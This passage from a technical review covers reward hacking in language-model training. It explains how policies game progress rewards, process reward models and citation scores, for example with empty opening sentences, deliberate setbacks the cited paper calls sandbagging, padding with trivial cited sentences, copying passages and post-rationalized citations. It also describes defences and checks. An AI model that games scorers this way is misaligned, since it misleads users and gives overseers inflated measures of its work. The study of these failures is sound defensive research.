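| Negative gains floored at zero | 0 | +0.20 | +0.20 | +2.00 |
| Negative gains given half weight | −0.10 | +0.20 | +0.10 | +1.00 |

A direct solution from a value of 0.5 earns at most 0.5, so with flooring, three mistakes and corrections already earn more than solving the problem. A developer could instead reward a step only when its value exceeds the highest so far on the path. Repeating the same mistake and correction would then earn nothing, but a path that reached 0.8 and ended at 0.1 would keep the full reward for reaching 0.8.

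Weights that depend on a step's position cause a milder problem. Suppose the first gain has a weight of 1 and the second a weight of 0.5. A path that goes from 0.30 to 0.90 and back to 0.30 earns 0.60 − 0.30 = +0.30, although it has made no net progress. If the weights only fall, the total can't exceed the first weight times the rise from the root to the highest value on the path. The policy therefore can't collect unlimited reward, but it can earn extra reward from a promising start that it then abandons. Rising weights favour an early setback followed by a late recovery. Applying an ordinary discount factor to plain gains also makes the weights fall, which is why the shaping formula multiplies the new potential by γ.

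The third change is to update the estimator while a path is still in progress. Suppose the old version rates the root at 0.30 and the first node at 0.60, so the first step earns +0.30. The new version also rates the root at 0.30, but it rates the first node at 0.40. If the next step changes nothing, it earns 0.40 − 0.40 = 0. The path has then earned +0.30, although the new version alone would give it +0.10. The extra +0.20 comes from the update, not from anything the policy did. This can happen when an agent's run lasts longer than the interval between updates, or when the training code stores old scores. Scoring the whole path again with one version removes the error.

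### How a tiny bonus can take over training

Telescoping also gives no protection if the training algorithm never adds up the gains. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, trained agents on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks. At each step, the agent predicted features of its next observation, such as its location, and the potential was the accuracy of that prediction. Success earned a reward of 10. The bonus at each step was 0.1 times the change in potential, so the bonuses in a whole run could total at most 0.1. Even so, a 4-billion-parameter agent trained with the bonus ended with a success rate of 1.0%, compared with 49.5% without it. The agent had learned to stay in situations it could predict perfectly, and it used up all 50 steps without completing the task.

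The cause was the normalization in group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common training algorithm. GRPO compares several attempts at the same task by subtracting their average reward and dividing by the standard deviation. Suppose four failed attempts have total gains of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. With a weight of 0.1, their rewards run from 0.02 to 0.08, and the standard deviation is 0.022. Normalization turns these rewards into −1.3, −0.4, +0.4 and +1.3. A weight of 0.01 would give the same four numbers, because the differences and the standard deviation shrink together. So when every attempt fails, the bonus becomes the whole training signal.

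Wang's training code normalized individual steps instead of whole attempts, so the bounded sum never entered the calculation. Agents also collapsed with weights of 0.03 and 0.01. When Wang removed only the division by the standard deviation, the success rate was 51.6%. The same setup without any bonus reached 52.6%, so the bonus made little difference there.

Prediction accuracy is a poor measure of progress on a household task, and a good estimate of value might not have caused a collapse. But the normalization would magnify its errors in the same way. Groups of failures are also most common on hard tasks, which are the ones developers want progress rewards for.

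### Training against two kinds of scorer

In March 2026, Tiwari and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on problems from AIME 2024. The reward came from two public process reward models, with no outcome reward to correct them.

The first scorer, Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-1.5B, estimates the chance of success, and the reward was its score for the last step. Cumulative progress is that score minus the root's value, but the training algorithm, GRPO, subtracts the average reward for the same problem, so subtracting the root's value first would have changed nothing. The experiment therefore directly tests cumulative progress with a learned estimator. The second scorer, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, is meant to find the first wrong step, and the reward was the lowest score of any step.

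| Scorer | Reward during training | Accuracy | What the policy learned to write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | Rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8 | Peaked at 3–4% | Elaborate solutions with faulty reasoning |
| First error | Reached 1.0 within 100 steps | Fell to 0% | A single opening sentence |

AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so an accuracy of 3% to 4% is about one problem.

With the first scorer, the rewording test described in the previous section removed 43% of the increase in reward. Rewording normally matters much less; it lowered a larger Skywork model's scores for ordinary solutions by only 0.02 on average. The policy had probably found phrasing that the first scorer overrates, although the test can't show which phrases.

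With the second scorer, every answer became "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." The sentence contains no error to penalize, but an accurate progress reward would give it about zero because it doesn't change the chance of success. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) found similar behaviour with a scorer trained on human step labels, which gave high rewards to empty or nonsensical answers. Replacing the human labels with labels from a model trained without them stopped the policy from writing trivial answers, but the policy then put its whole solution into one long step.

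Tests on fixed texts did not predict which scorer would resist gaming. Tiwari and colleagues inserted false assumptions into solutions, which lowered the average score by 0.78 with the Qwen scorer but by only 0.15 with the larger Skywork model. Changing the numbers in the question but not the solution lowered the score by 0.85 with Qwen and 0.45 with Skywork. Although the Qwen scorer was more sensitive to both changes, the policy trained against it reached the maximum reward within 100 steps. The test texts all contained attempted solutions, so the tests did not measure how the scorer would rate an answer that attempted nothing.

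In a separate test, an automated search for text that raises the scores of wrong solutions worked well against the small Skywork model but much less well against the two larger scorers.

The training results come from two scorers and one small policy that could solve almost none of the problems. A policy that often succeeds might improve for a while before it starts to exploit the scorer, and an outcome reward would make useless answers less rewarding. Still, the experiment shows that a policy can score near the maximum while getting almost every problem wrong, even when the scorer was designed to estimate the chance of a correct answer.

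### When the prover no longer resembles the policy

A progress reward measures how much a step helps the prover, but the policy changes during training. Suppose the policy has learned a compact notation. It finishes correctly 80% of the time after a compact step and 70% of the time after a spelled-out one. The prover hasn't learned the notation, so it finishes correctly 30% of the time after the compact step and 60% after the spelled-out one. The reward is therefore 0.30 higher for the spelled-out step, although the policy would do better with the compact one. This happens even though the success rates in this example are estimated perfectly, because they are the prover's rather than the policy's.

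Trained verifiers have another problem, because the policy begins to write text unlike anything in their training data. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) trained a value model on 10,000 runs of an initial agent and used it to train the next version. The process reward kept rising on validation tasks, while the success rate peaked and then fell. The team tried an ensemble of reward models, each trained on a different part of the data, but all their scores rose together. The models were all trained on runs of the same initial agent, so they probably made the same mistakes.

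Researchers knew of this problem before language models became the main application. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) noted that agents learn to exploit a frozen reward model, and recommended training it alongside the agent. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) tested a less demanding version of this idea. The method retrains the reward model at intervals, giving more weight to old examples that the current policy would be more likely to generate. This clearly improved results in summarization and chatbot tasks. The reward models were trained on human preferences, so the result doesn't establish how often a progress verifier needs retraining.

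Drift is sometimes slow to do harm. In experiments by Setlur and colleagues, a verifier based on the starting policy kept helping after the trained policy had surpassed the starting one. Retraining also creates a problem, because every update changes the estimator and all the values on a path have to come from the same version.

### Partial credit and near-misses

Developers reward progress in failed attempts because hard tasks otherwise provide almost no signal. If a policy solves a task once in 100 attempts, a group of 16 attempts contains no success 85% of the time. *Explorer-Zero* (2026) calculates that it would take at least 299 attempts per task to bring the share of groups with identical rewards below 5%. It therefore also rewards completed subtasks, but a failed attempt that completes every subtask earns as much as a successful one.

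A policy may earn more reward on average by reliably coming close than by sometimes succeeding, even if a success earns a little more than a near miss. Suppose policy A solves a task 30% of the time, and its failures complete 20% of the work. Policy B solves it 10% of the time, and its failures complete 90%. If the reward is the share of the work completed, A averages 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.20 = 0.44 and B averages 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.91. Training would favour B, although it succeeds a third as often as A.

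Three systems from 2026 limit the gaming of progress rewards. *SHAPE* (April) estimates progress from fresh completions and penalizes long segments. Progressive point matching (September) counts how many points of a reference solution the policy has reached. *TEV* (Hu, Pramanick and colleagues, October) compares an agent's files with a hidden correct version.

| System | Source of the progress measure | Most a failure can earn | Least a success can earn |
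|---|---|---|---|
| *SHAPE* | Completions checked against a known answer | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Progressive point matching, 10 points | A judge or program with a reference solution | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| *TEV* | A program with the hidden correct state | 0.25 | 1.25 |

### SHAPE: no bonus for recovering from a setback

*SHAPE* responds to a flaw in an earlier method, meta reinforcement fine-tuning (MRT), which rewards each segment with the final outcome minus the value before the segment. Suppose a solution starts at a value of 0.5, takes a wrong turn and still ends correctly:

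| Segment | Value before and after | MRT bonus | Step gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong turn | 0.5 → 0.1 | +0.5 | −0.4 |
| Recovery | 0.1 → 0.8 | +0.9 | +0.7 |
| Final part | 0.8 → 1.0 | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| Total | | +1.6 | +0.5 |

A direct route from 0.5 to 0.8 to 1.0 would earn only +0.7 under MRT, so the detour more than doubles the bonus, even though the step gains add up to +0.5 on both routes. *SHAPE* calls this exploit sandbagging. During training with MRT, the share of segments that lowered the value fluctuated and sometimes rose sharply late in the run, while with *SHAPE* it declined steadily. This is consistent with sandbagging, but ordinary mistakes also lower the value, so it doesn't prove that the policy learned to create setbacks.

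The length-dependent discount described earlier gives a detour a slightly negative total reward. With γ = 0.95, a fall in value from 0.5 to 0.3 and a return to 0.5 receive −0.215 + 0.175 = −0.04. If the discount is too strong, it also penalizes real progress. A segment that raises the value from 0.625 to 0.875 receives +0.163 at γ = 0.9 but −0.013 at γ = 0.7. Training collapsed when γ could fall as low as 0.7, because the policy cut its reasoning short to avoid the penalty.

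The paper derives 0.875 as the lowest safe γ, because with any lower value, a step that raises the chance of success from 7/8 to 1 would lose reward. This limit seems too strict in practice, since accuracy with a minimum of 0.8 stayed close to accuracy with the standard 0.9.

*SHAPE* is harder to game with fluent text than a trained verifier is. At each boundary, it stops the policy, prompts it several times for a final answer within 16 tokens, and counts the correct answers. A convincing but wrong argument doesn't raise this count. However, the method needs a known answer for every training problem, and it measures whether the policy can answer immediately, which is not quite the same as its chance of success with more time.

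The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, in per cent:

| Base model | Outcome only (GRPO) | MRT | *SHAPE* | Change in tokens from GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 52.1 | 51.9 | 54.7 | −31.8% |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 55.6 | 57.1 | 59.4 | −30.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 74.4 | 74.2 | 77.5 | −23.3% |

### Progressive point matching: full credit for another route

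*Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* divides a reference solution into intermediate results, such as lemmas, and rewards the policy the first time it reaches each one. A result still counts as reached if the policy later goes wrong, so the gains are never negative. Because each result is rewarded only once, the policy can't collect extra reward by losing progress and regaining it, as it can when negative progress rewards are floored at zero.

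Rewarding the fraction of reference points matched would penalize correct solutions that take a different route. With ten reference points, such a solution might match only four and earn 0.4, while a failed attempt that matched nine would earn 0.9. The method therefore counts a point as reached once the policy has reached everything that depends on it. The final answer depends on all the points, so reaching it always earns full credit.

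The paper proves that the best policies are then the same as under an outcome reward, if some policy reaches the answer with probability 1. Without that condition, a policy that produces near-misses can still earn the highest reward. Policies A and B from the example above would earn 0.44 and 0.91 here too.

In tests on GSM-Infinite, which generates arithmetic word problems of adjustable length, the advantage appeared on the longer problems. The table gives success rates in per cent for a 1.7-billion-parameter model:

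| Training reward | Length 8 | Length 16 | Length 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 68.4 | 8.4 | 9.1 |
| Logical correctness of each segment | 32.9 | 7.5 | 8.0 |
| Points reached, credited to the whole answer | 75.8 | 33.4 | 8.9 |
| Points reached, credited to each segment | 65.2 | 41.5 | 19.1 |

On real competition problems, a model trained with the method scored higher than one trained with outcome rewards only on HMMT 2025 (37.9% against 35.4%), but lower on AIME 2025 (53.5% against 56.0%).

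On problems that the starting model had never solved in 16 attempts, a policy trained with a limit of 8,000 tokens learned to guess an answer early and stop. A policy trained with a limit of 4,000 did as well or better when both were tested with 16,000. The researchers suspect that the longer limit made some correct answers reachable, which pressured the policy to finish in time. With the shorter limit, the policy never succeeded, and its entire reward came from intermediate points.

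### TEV: any success above any failure

Hu and colleagues build each training task backwards from its solution. A program first creates a complete, correct set of data, such as the records of a retail warehouse. It then corrupts the files in known ways, and the agent must repair them. Because the correct data is known, another program can measure progress after every turn without a trained verifier.

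The progress measure Φ runs from 0 to 1 and is a weighted sum over stages of the work. Each stage's credit is limited by the weakest stage it depends on, so a correct summary built on a wrong table earns nothing. For an attempt that ends in state $s_T$, the reward is:

$$R = \mathbf{1}[\text{pass}] + 0.25\,\Phi(s_T)$$

A pass always receives a reward of 1.25, and a failure receives at most 0.25. An agent that finishes all the work but never submits it gets only 0.25.

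This ordering holds for single attempts but can fail for averages. Policy A in the example above would earn an average of 0.30 × 1.25 + 0.70 × 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.41, and B would earn 0.33, so the better policy scores higher. If A succeeded only 20% of the time, it would earn 0.29 and B would score higher. Hu and colleagues prove that with a weight of 0.25, such a reversal is possible only when the two success rates differ by less than 20 percentage points. That leaves considerable room for error on hard tasks, where most success rates are below 20%. A smaller weight would narrow this range but also weaken the signal from failures unless the training algorithm rescales it.

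Before admitting a task, the team checks that 14 kinds of cheating, such as submitting empty files or copying the input, earn no progress. The progress scorer and the final verifier are separate programs, so that a mistake in one is less likely to occur in the other. Hu and colleagues cite the collapse Wang reported and argue that their agents avoid it because Φ measures exact progress towards the correct state. Their training algorithm also appears to subtract a group average without dividing by the standard deviation, which would remove the step that caused the collapse.

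Training a 27-billion-parameter model on 1,170 such tasks raised the share of its attempts that fully solved a task from 12% to 16% on the computing and mathematics part of Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks. With five attempts per task, the share of tasks solved at least once rose from 17% to 28%, level with GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. This part of the benchmark has 18 tasks, so the rise from 17% to 28% means two more tasks solved.

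An experiment with a 9-billion-parameter model compared reward rules on the same training tasks. The model's average graded score was 0.29 with the *TEV* reward and 0.25 with the pass reward alone. The score was also 0.29 when the reward after every turn was the level of Φ instead of its change, but more attempts ran out of space before submitting anything. An agent can collect that reward repeatedly by staying in a good state, much as the policy trained on a prover's values could collect reward by rephrasing the question.

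Neither the exact progress measure nor the hidden answer is available for most real work, so these results don't carry over to a learned estimate of progress. Developers can more easily reuse the ordering, by making the largest possible progress bonus smaller than the reward for passing wherever a reliable final check exists.

### Checks on a progress reward

As with per-step rewards, the main check is a held-out verifier that isn't part of the reward. If the verifier is a model, it should have different training data from the scorer. Tiwari and colleagues suggest combining scorers with complementary strengths, and their two scorers failed in different ways. The ensemble in *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* didn't protect against gaming, so several verifiers of the same kind are a weak substitute for an independent one.

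The rewording test also applies to progress rewards. Some scorers give any reworded text a slightly lower score, so the drop is easier to interpret when compared with the drop for answers from the untrained policy.

A developer can test the estimate directly by having the prover generate 16 new completions from each of the 100 highest-scoring nodes, then comparing the average success rate with the average estimate. The standard error of that success rate is at most 0.05, so an estimate of 0.90 against a success rate of 0.50 is clear evidence of overrating. Some shortfall is normal, because choosing the highest scores also tends to select nodes that were overestimated. The developer can distinguish this effect from a growing problem by repeating the comparison on randomly chosen nodes and at several points in training.

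Progressive point matching used a similar test to choose the instructions for its judge. The team gave the policy longer and longer parts of the reference solution and let it continue from there. The judge's measure of progress should rise with the policy's success rate. With the chosen instructions, the measure had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the success rate, compared with 0.77 for a standard grading prompt.

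Running the completions with the current policy as well as the prover can help identify the problem. If both usually fail from high-scoring nodes, the verifier is overrating those nodes and needs new training data from them. If the prover usually succeeds but the policy doesn't, the verifier's scores are accurate for the prover, and a prover closer to the policy is needed.

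## How citation scores are gamed

In mathematics, a developer can test a progress reward by having the prover finish the solutions and counting the correct ones. Questions that need cited sources often have no single correct answer, so a citation score relies on an entailment model instead. A policy can get a high score from this model by padding its answer, copying text or citing passages it never used.

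### What an attribution score leaves out

An entailment model compares a sentence only with the cited passages, so citing an outdated passage scores as well as citing an accurate one. In the field-goal example, Justin Tucker broke Matt Prater's 64-yard NFL record in 2021 with a 66-yard kick, but a system that searches the 2018 copy of Wikipedia would still get a full citation score for naming Prater as the record holder.

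The score also doesn't depend on whether the cited text answers the question. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model answers from passages that a search tool found. A user asks how long Gabby is in a coma in *The Choice*. The model answers "three months", but it attaches all five of its citations to the words "novel" and "the choice". Citations like these can raise an average citation score even though the fact the user wanted has no source.

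The score also doesn't depend on whether the model used the passage to produce its answer. A model can write from memory that Berlin is the capital of Germany, then correctly cite any passage that supports this. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalization.

### Dilution and redundant citations

An answer with only one sentence, which is unsupported, has a citation recall of 0. Adding three trivial sentences with good citations, such as "A field goal is a way to score in American football", raises recall to 0.75. If each sentence has one citation, precision and F1 are also 0.75. With nine trivial sentences, the score would be 0.90, even though the unsupported sentence is still there.

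Padding can also mislead a search. A path with two informative sentences, one of them unsupported, scores 0.5. The padded path scores 0.75, although it also has one unsupported sentence and tells the reader less.

Citations can dilute errors too, depending on the precision rule. ALCE, the benchmark for Think&Cite, comes from Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*. It counts a citation as irrelevant only if the passage can't support the sentence alone and the other cited passages can support it without that one. The rule printed in the Think&Cite paper omits the first condition. The table gives the precision of each citation under both rules, when the passages together support the sentence:

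| Cited passages | ALCE | Think&Cite, as printed |
|---|---|---|
| Two that each suffice alone | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 |
| Two that each support half of the sentence | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
| One that suffices and one on another topic | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| One that suffices and one that supports half | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |

Gao and colleagues deliberately allow redundant sources, because human writers often use them to add credibility. But this also lets extra good citations offset a bad one. If an answer has one supported and one unsupported sentence, with one citation each, precision, recall and F1 are all 0.5. Citing three sufficient passages for the supported sentence raises precision to 0.75 and F1 to 0.6. Under the printed rule, the same change would lower F1 to 0.

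Neither rule gives credit for the partly supporting passage in the last row. *ALiiCE* (2024), which scores individual claims instead of whole sentences, argues that citing such a passage can be reasonable.

### Copying a passage

The easiest way to write a sentence that a passage supports is to copy it from the passage. Gao and colleagues tested two such shortcuts on ASQA. One returned the best-matching passage as the answer and cited it. The other returned only the first two sentences of that passage. Their fluency score compares the text with human-written answers.

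| Answer | Citation recall | Exact-match recall | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by ChatGPT | 73.6 | 40.4 | 66.6 |
| Whole passage | 99.4 | 35.1 | 20.8 |
| First two sentences | 98.7 | 18.9 | 67.2 |

Gao and colleagues conclude that ALCE is robust to shortcuts, because copying the whole passage lowers fluency and copying two sentences lowers correctness. This protection depends on reporting fluency, correctness and citation quality together. The five best-matching passages together contain 56.8% of the reference answers, so pasting in all five would give an exact-match recall of 56.8% with nearly perfect citations. That is higher than the 50.1% Li and Ng report for Think&Cite. Only the fluency score would reveal the copying, and they don't report one. Their published scores therefore can't rule out copying, though this doesn't mean that their system copies.

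### How often the entailment model is wrong

Gao and colleagues also had human raters check a sample of answers. ALCE's entailment model, TRUE, agreed with the raters on 85.1% of judgements about whether a sentence was fully supported and 77.6% of judgements about individual citations. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.70 for sentence support and 0.53 for individual citations.

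TRUE detected 82.3% of the sentences that the raters considered unsupported and accepted the rest. It was also too strict about individual citations. The raters disagreed with about a third of those it flagged as irrelevant, partly because it can't recognize partial support. *ALiiCE* found that errors also occur when several passages joined together exceed the length the model can process.

Generating more candidates makes a search more likely to find an unsupported sentence that TRUE wrongly accepts. If the search generates three unsupported candidates and the errors are independent, the chance that TRUE wrongly accepts at least one is 1 − 0.823³, or 44%.

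### The shared judge in Think&Cite

Think&Cite also uses TRUE to compute the attribution score that guides its search. If TRUE wrongly accepts a sentence and its citation during the search, it will accept them again in the benchmark. Part of the improvement in citation scores therefore comes from optimizing the same measure that the benchmark uses.

A simpler experiment gives an idea of how large that part might be. Gao and colleagues used TRUE to choose the best of four ChatGPT answers by citation recall, then compared its grades with those of human raters:

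| Dataset and grader | Recall, one answer | Recall, best of four | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA, TRUE | 75.3 | 83.9 | 8.6 |
| ASQA, human raters | 74.7 | 79.3 | 4.6 |
| ELI5, TRUE | 52.8 | 63.0 | 10.2 |
| ELI5, human raters | 50.8 | 59.7 | 8.9 |

The raters confirmed about half of the gain on ASQA and almost nine tenths of it on ELI5. The sample was small, so these fractions are rough. Think&Cite considers up to 90 candidate sentences, which gives it more chances to select sentences that TRUE misjudges, and Li and Ng report no human ratings.

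Exact-match recall is more independent evidence, because it doesn't use TRUE. Think&Cite also raised it on ASQA, and removing the attribution score lowered it. The answer score on ELI5 is less independent, because ALCE uses TRUE to check whether the answer supports each of three claims taken from a reference answer.

### Correct citations to passages the model didn't use

Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful if the passage was among those retrieved, supports the statement and had a causal effect on it. An entailment model can test only whether the passage supports the statement. To look for post-rationalization, they took short phrases for which Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters, had given citations in its answers, added them to other passages and asked the same questions again. The model cited the altered passage for the phrase in 12% of cases when the passage was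 random, 57% when it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% when the original answer had cited it for something else.

In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and added a control without the planted words. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article about Ledger. When they added four words of that answer to the end of a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited the summary instead, although the Ledger article was still available.

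They also tested three search agents that other teams had trained from the same model with reinforcement learning, mainly by rewarding correct final answers. The table gives the percentage of cited sentences for which the citation moved to a previously uncited passage with planted words:

| Dataset | Original model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 14.0 | 12.8 | 14.1 | 14.7 |
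| QAMPARI | 9.1 | 13.4 | 7.5 | 12.2 |
| HAGRID | 14.8 | 13.8 | 13.6 | 18.6 |
| RAGTruth | 2.9 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 5.9 |

All these rates would be zero without the planted words, because the original answers never cited those passages for those sentences. Only R-Search's increase on RAGTruth was a statistically significant change from the original model. The study was large enough to reliably detect differences of about seven percentage points, so a large improvement would probably have been detected. Training a policy on correct answers does not reward it for citing the passage it used.

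The control matters when the altered passage is one the original answer already cited elsewhere. The original model had cited such passages in all of its original answers, so citing them somewhere in 79% to 90% of its new answers is less alarming than it looks. Counting only citations for the relevant sentence gave rates of 11% to 20%. These are far below the 55% that Wallat and colleagues found, but the two studies used different models and counting rules.

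The planted phrases are weaker evidence of unfaithful citation than they may seem, because the altered passage does contain some of the answer's words. A model that cites it may be following the instruction to use the passages. Khan and Bhuyan didn't check the cases by hand. They also gave every agent the same five passages, so an agent that runs its own searches might cite differently.

### Training on a support score

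Reinforcement learning can turn copying from an occasional shortcut into the policy's main way of answering. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, trained models on the share of sentences that the retrieved passages support. This is close to citation recall, but it checks each sentence against all the passages, not only the cited ones. Let $s_c$ be the share of copied sentences that have support, $s_a$ the same share for sentences the model writes itself, and $\rho$ the proportion of sentences that are copied. The reward is:

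$$R = s_a + \rho\,(s_c - s_a)$$

If $s_c$ is 0.95 and $s_a$ is 0.80, copying 70% of the sentences instead of 40% raises the reward from 0.86 to 0.905, even though the model's own sentences are no more reliable. This incentive to copy exists in practice, because before training, the sentences that Qwen3.5-9B wrote itself on ASQA were unsupported 3.7 times as often as the ones it copied.

The table shows what the model did after training. A trivial sentence is one that the question alone supports, such as "The song was released" in answer to a question about a song. All figures except the word counts are percentages.

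| Training | Reward | Copied text | Words per answer | Trivial sentences | Refusals | Exact-match recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 38.8 | 74 | 21.5 | 6.1 | 45.5 |
| GRPO | 98.9 | 72.8 | 14 | 18.1 | 0.0 | 27.6 |
| GRPO with a drift penalty | 92.3 | 39.2 | 60 | 28.5 | 14.7 | 41.8 |
| GRPO with a copying penalty | 92.0 | 11.8 | 37 | 67.4 | 64.5 | 20.2 |

Plain GRPO nearly maximized the reward with short, mostly copied answers that contained far fewer of the reference facts. The drift penalty stopped the increase in copying, but refusals more than doubled. With the copying penalty, the model declined to answer most questions.

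Search agents can also game rewards through their use of tools, which *Proof-of-Use* (2025) calls tool-call hacking. A reward that only counts citations would be even easier to exploit than a support score. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) compared models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant. Asking for sources increased the odds of fabricated citations more in the post-trained models, with a ratio of 6.75 between the two effects, or 2.28 after adjusting for the number of citations. A simple score based on surface features would have rewarded the post-trained models for this. But the study doesn't establish that any reward caused the fabrication, because these models may just be more likely to try to follow an instruction they can't carry out.

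### Scoring each sentence separately

A fixed penalty for each unsupported sentence can't be diluted, since three trivial sentences don't remove the error. On its own, however, it makes an empty answer the safest choice. Pham and colleagues avoid this by giving positive credit only to useful sentences. A sentence gets no credit if at least half its words are copied in runs of five or more, if the question alone supports it, or if the checker gives it a probability of support $p$ of 0.5 or less. Otherwise its credit is:

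$$1 - \frac{\ln p}{\ln 0.5}$$

This gives 0.85 for $p = 0.9$ and 0.26 for $p = 0.6$. The method then compares each sentence with all the sentences sampled for the same question. If there are four, with credits of 0.85, 0.26, 0 and 0, subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives +1.65, −0.05, −0.80 and −0.80. Training therefore discourages copied and unsupported sentences even when the rest of their answer is good. Ordinary GRPO gives every sentence in an answer the same signal. Among sentences whose probability it changed in samples from the untrained models, it would have reinforced 72.0% of the copied ones and 75.5% of the original, supported ones.

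Pham and colleagues tested the method with four models on five datasets. Among sentences the model wrote itself, the share that was unsupported fell by a median of 38%, according to a judge not used in training. A second independent checker found 46% more supported original sentences per answer. Human annotators who blindly checked answers to 250 ELI5 questions found 24.8% of sentences unsupported, compared with 33.2% before training. Without the test for trivial sentences, the error rate on one dataset rose from 3.7% to 7.5%.

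Close paraphrases still pass the copying test, although the trained models wrote fewer of them than the original models in most settings. The trained models also refused less often when the passages didn't contain an answer, even though refusing would have been better. Copying isn't a failure where readers want exact quotations.

### Independent judges and coverage

Evaluating answers with a different judge, as in the FineRef experiments, can reveal sentences that scored well only because of the first judge's mistakes. It won't reveal copying, because copied sentences are usually supported. Human labelers of an existing set of answers found 1.9% of copied sentences unsupported, compared with 12.2% of the others, and two independent checkers found a similar gap.

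A coverage requirement addresses this by measuring how much of the expected answer appears in the text. Coverage scores exposed the two-sentence shortcut in ALCE and fell sharply in the GRPO run that learned to copy. But measuring coverage requires reference answers or a list of required facts, and a long enough answer can score well by including everything. Coverage is therefore more useful together with a length limit or a fluency score. On one dataset, *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards* (2024) also measured the share of claims that are factual.

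Some tasks allow a reward without an entailment model. *ATTRICITE* (2026) trains a 4-billion-parameter search agent to find the paper that a human author cited in a given passage. The reward depends only on whether the agent selects that paper, so padding and copying don't help. But the reward can penalize the agent for selecting a different paper that would support the passage equally well, and the agent doesn't learn to write supported text from it.

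Before training starts, it is worth testing whether content-free additions raise the score. *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (2024) looked for phrases that were common in highly rated summaries, added harmless ones to other summaries and measured the change in score. The same test works on a citation score if the added sentences have valid citations.

### Deleting or changing the cited passage

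Deleting a cited passage and running the question again tests whether the answer depended on it. If the cited sentence stays the same and no other passage supports it, the model probably wrote it from memory. If another passage does support it, the result is inconclusive. Changing a fact in the passage is often more informative. If "64 yards" becomes "61 yards" and the model still writes 64, it isn't relying on that passage for the number.

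Wallat and colleagues propose testing faithfulness by altering the cited information, but their experiment only added phrases to other passages, so there is less evidence about how well deletion works. The developer should also rerun the original prompt unchanged, because randomly sampled answers can differ anyway.

Khan and Bhuyan suggest using their planting test during training and penalizing the model whenever its citation moves to the altered passage. They haven't trained a model this way. Their planted words always come at the end of a passage, so a model might learn to ignore endings instead of learning to cite the passage it used. Varying the position would make that shortcut harder to learn.

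### Human audits

*Large Language Model Sourcing* (2025), a survey, calls human evaluation the gold standard for nuanced assessment of citations. A human audit is most useful when it covers the answers that the search or training selected, because a judge can score ordinary answers accurately but overrate selected ones. On ASQA, citation recall as measured by TRUE was 0.6 points above the human figure for single answers but 4.6 points above it for the best of four. A gap that widens with more search or training suggests that the search or the policy is exploiting the judge.

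With 300 sentences and an error rate of 20%, the standard error is about 2.3 percentage points, so a modest audit can detect a large gap. Raters should also see the question and judge whether each sentence helps to answer it, because otherwise trivial sentences will pass. Raters can't detect post-rationalization by comparing a sentence with its source, because the source may fully support it. Detecting it requires rerunning the model with the passage changed or removed.
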